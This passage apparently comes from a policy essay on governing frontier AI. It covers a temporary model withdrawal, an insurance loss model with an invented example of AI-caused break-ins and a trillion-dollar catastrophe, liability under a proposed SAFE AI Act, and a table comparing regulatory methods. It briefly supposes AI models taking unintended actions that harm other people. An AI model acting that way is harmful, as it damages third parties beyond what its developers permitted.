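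The Fable withdrawal was a short pause with a different kind of exit condition. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Giving defenders time to prepare is a sensible reason for a delay, but outsiders could not check whether this condition had been met.

### Insurance and the size of the loss

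Insurers need to know roughly how often a loss occurs and how large it can be. Carpenter sets this out with a simple model from insurance, in which the total loss is the sum of the costs of all the accidents in a period:

total loss = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of accidents and each *Y* is the cost of one. Even this model needs a distribution for the costs, and choosing one requires some idea of what could go wrong. In an invented example, an AI company causes one $5 million break-in a year and might also cause a $1 trillion catastrophe.

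| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Expected cost of break-ins | Expected cost of the catastrophe | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | $100 million | $105 million |

The fair price varies by a factor of more than 17 across the rows, and nobody can say which row is right. An insurer would probably cover the break-ins and exclude the catastrophe. Congress solved a similar problem for rockets and reactors by capping the amount companies must insure, but in those cases it had at least a rough estimate of the largest loss.

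The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This liability gives a company a reason to prevent break-ins, but it is a weaker deterrent against losses larger than the company can pay. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic went public in November at a value of $1.3 trillion, but its shares would be worth much less after a catastrophe. Smaller developers would go bankrupt from much smaller losses.

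A shared fund like the one for nuclear reactors might suit AI better than it suits rockets, because several large companies compete at the frontier and could press one another for better safeguards. The fund would still cover only the losses its members could afford.

### How far each method carries over

| Method | What it needs | How far AI meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-style approval | A fixed product, known harms and visible experiments | Poorly. Models have many versions, and the list of harms is incomplete |
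| Licensing companies | Developers that the regulator can identify and inspect | Well for the largest companies, poorly for small or foreign ones |
| Staged release of hosted models | Limited exposure and a way to withdraw | Fairly well, if the steps are small and include hostile testing |
| Staged release of downloadable models | The same | Hardly at all after publication, so the main decision must come first |
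| Staged internal use | Access for evaluators before release | Possible, but current US practice centers on release |
| Numerical risk limit | A credible estimate of probability and harm | Not for catastrophes. Capability thresholds are a partial substitute |
| Pause | A definable activity, verification and an exit condition | Partly. Large training runs are visible, but capability is hard to define and rivals abroad may continue |
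| Insurance | A bounded loss with a rough probability | Reasonably well for break-ins and similar harm, poorly for catastrophes |
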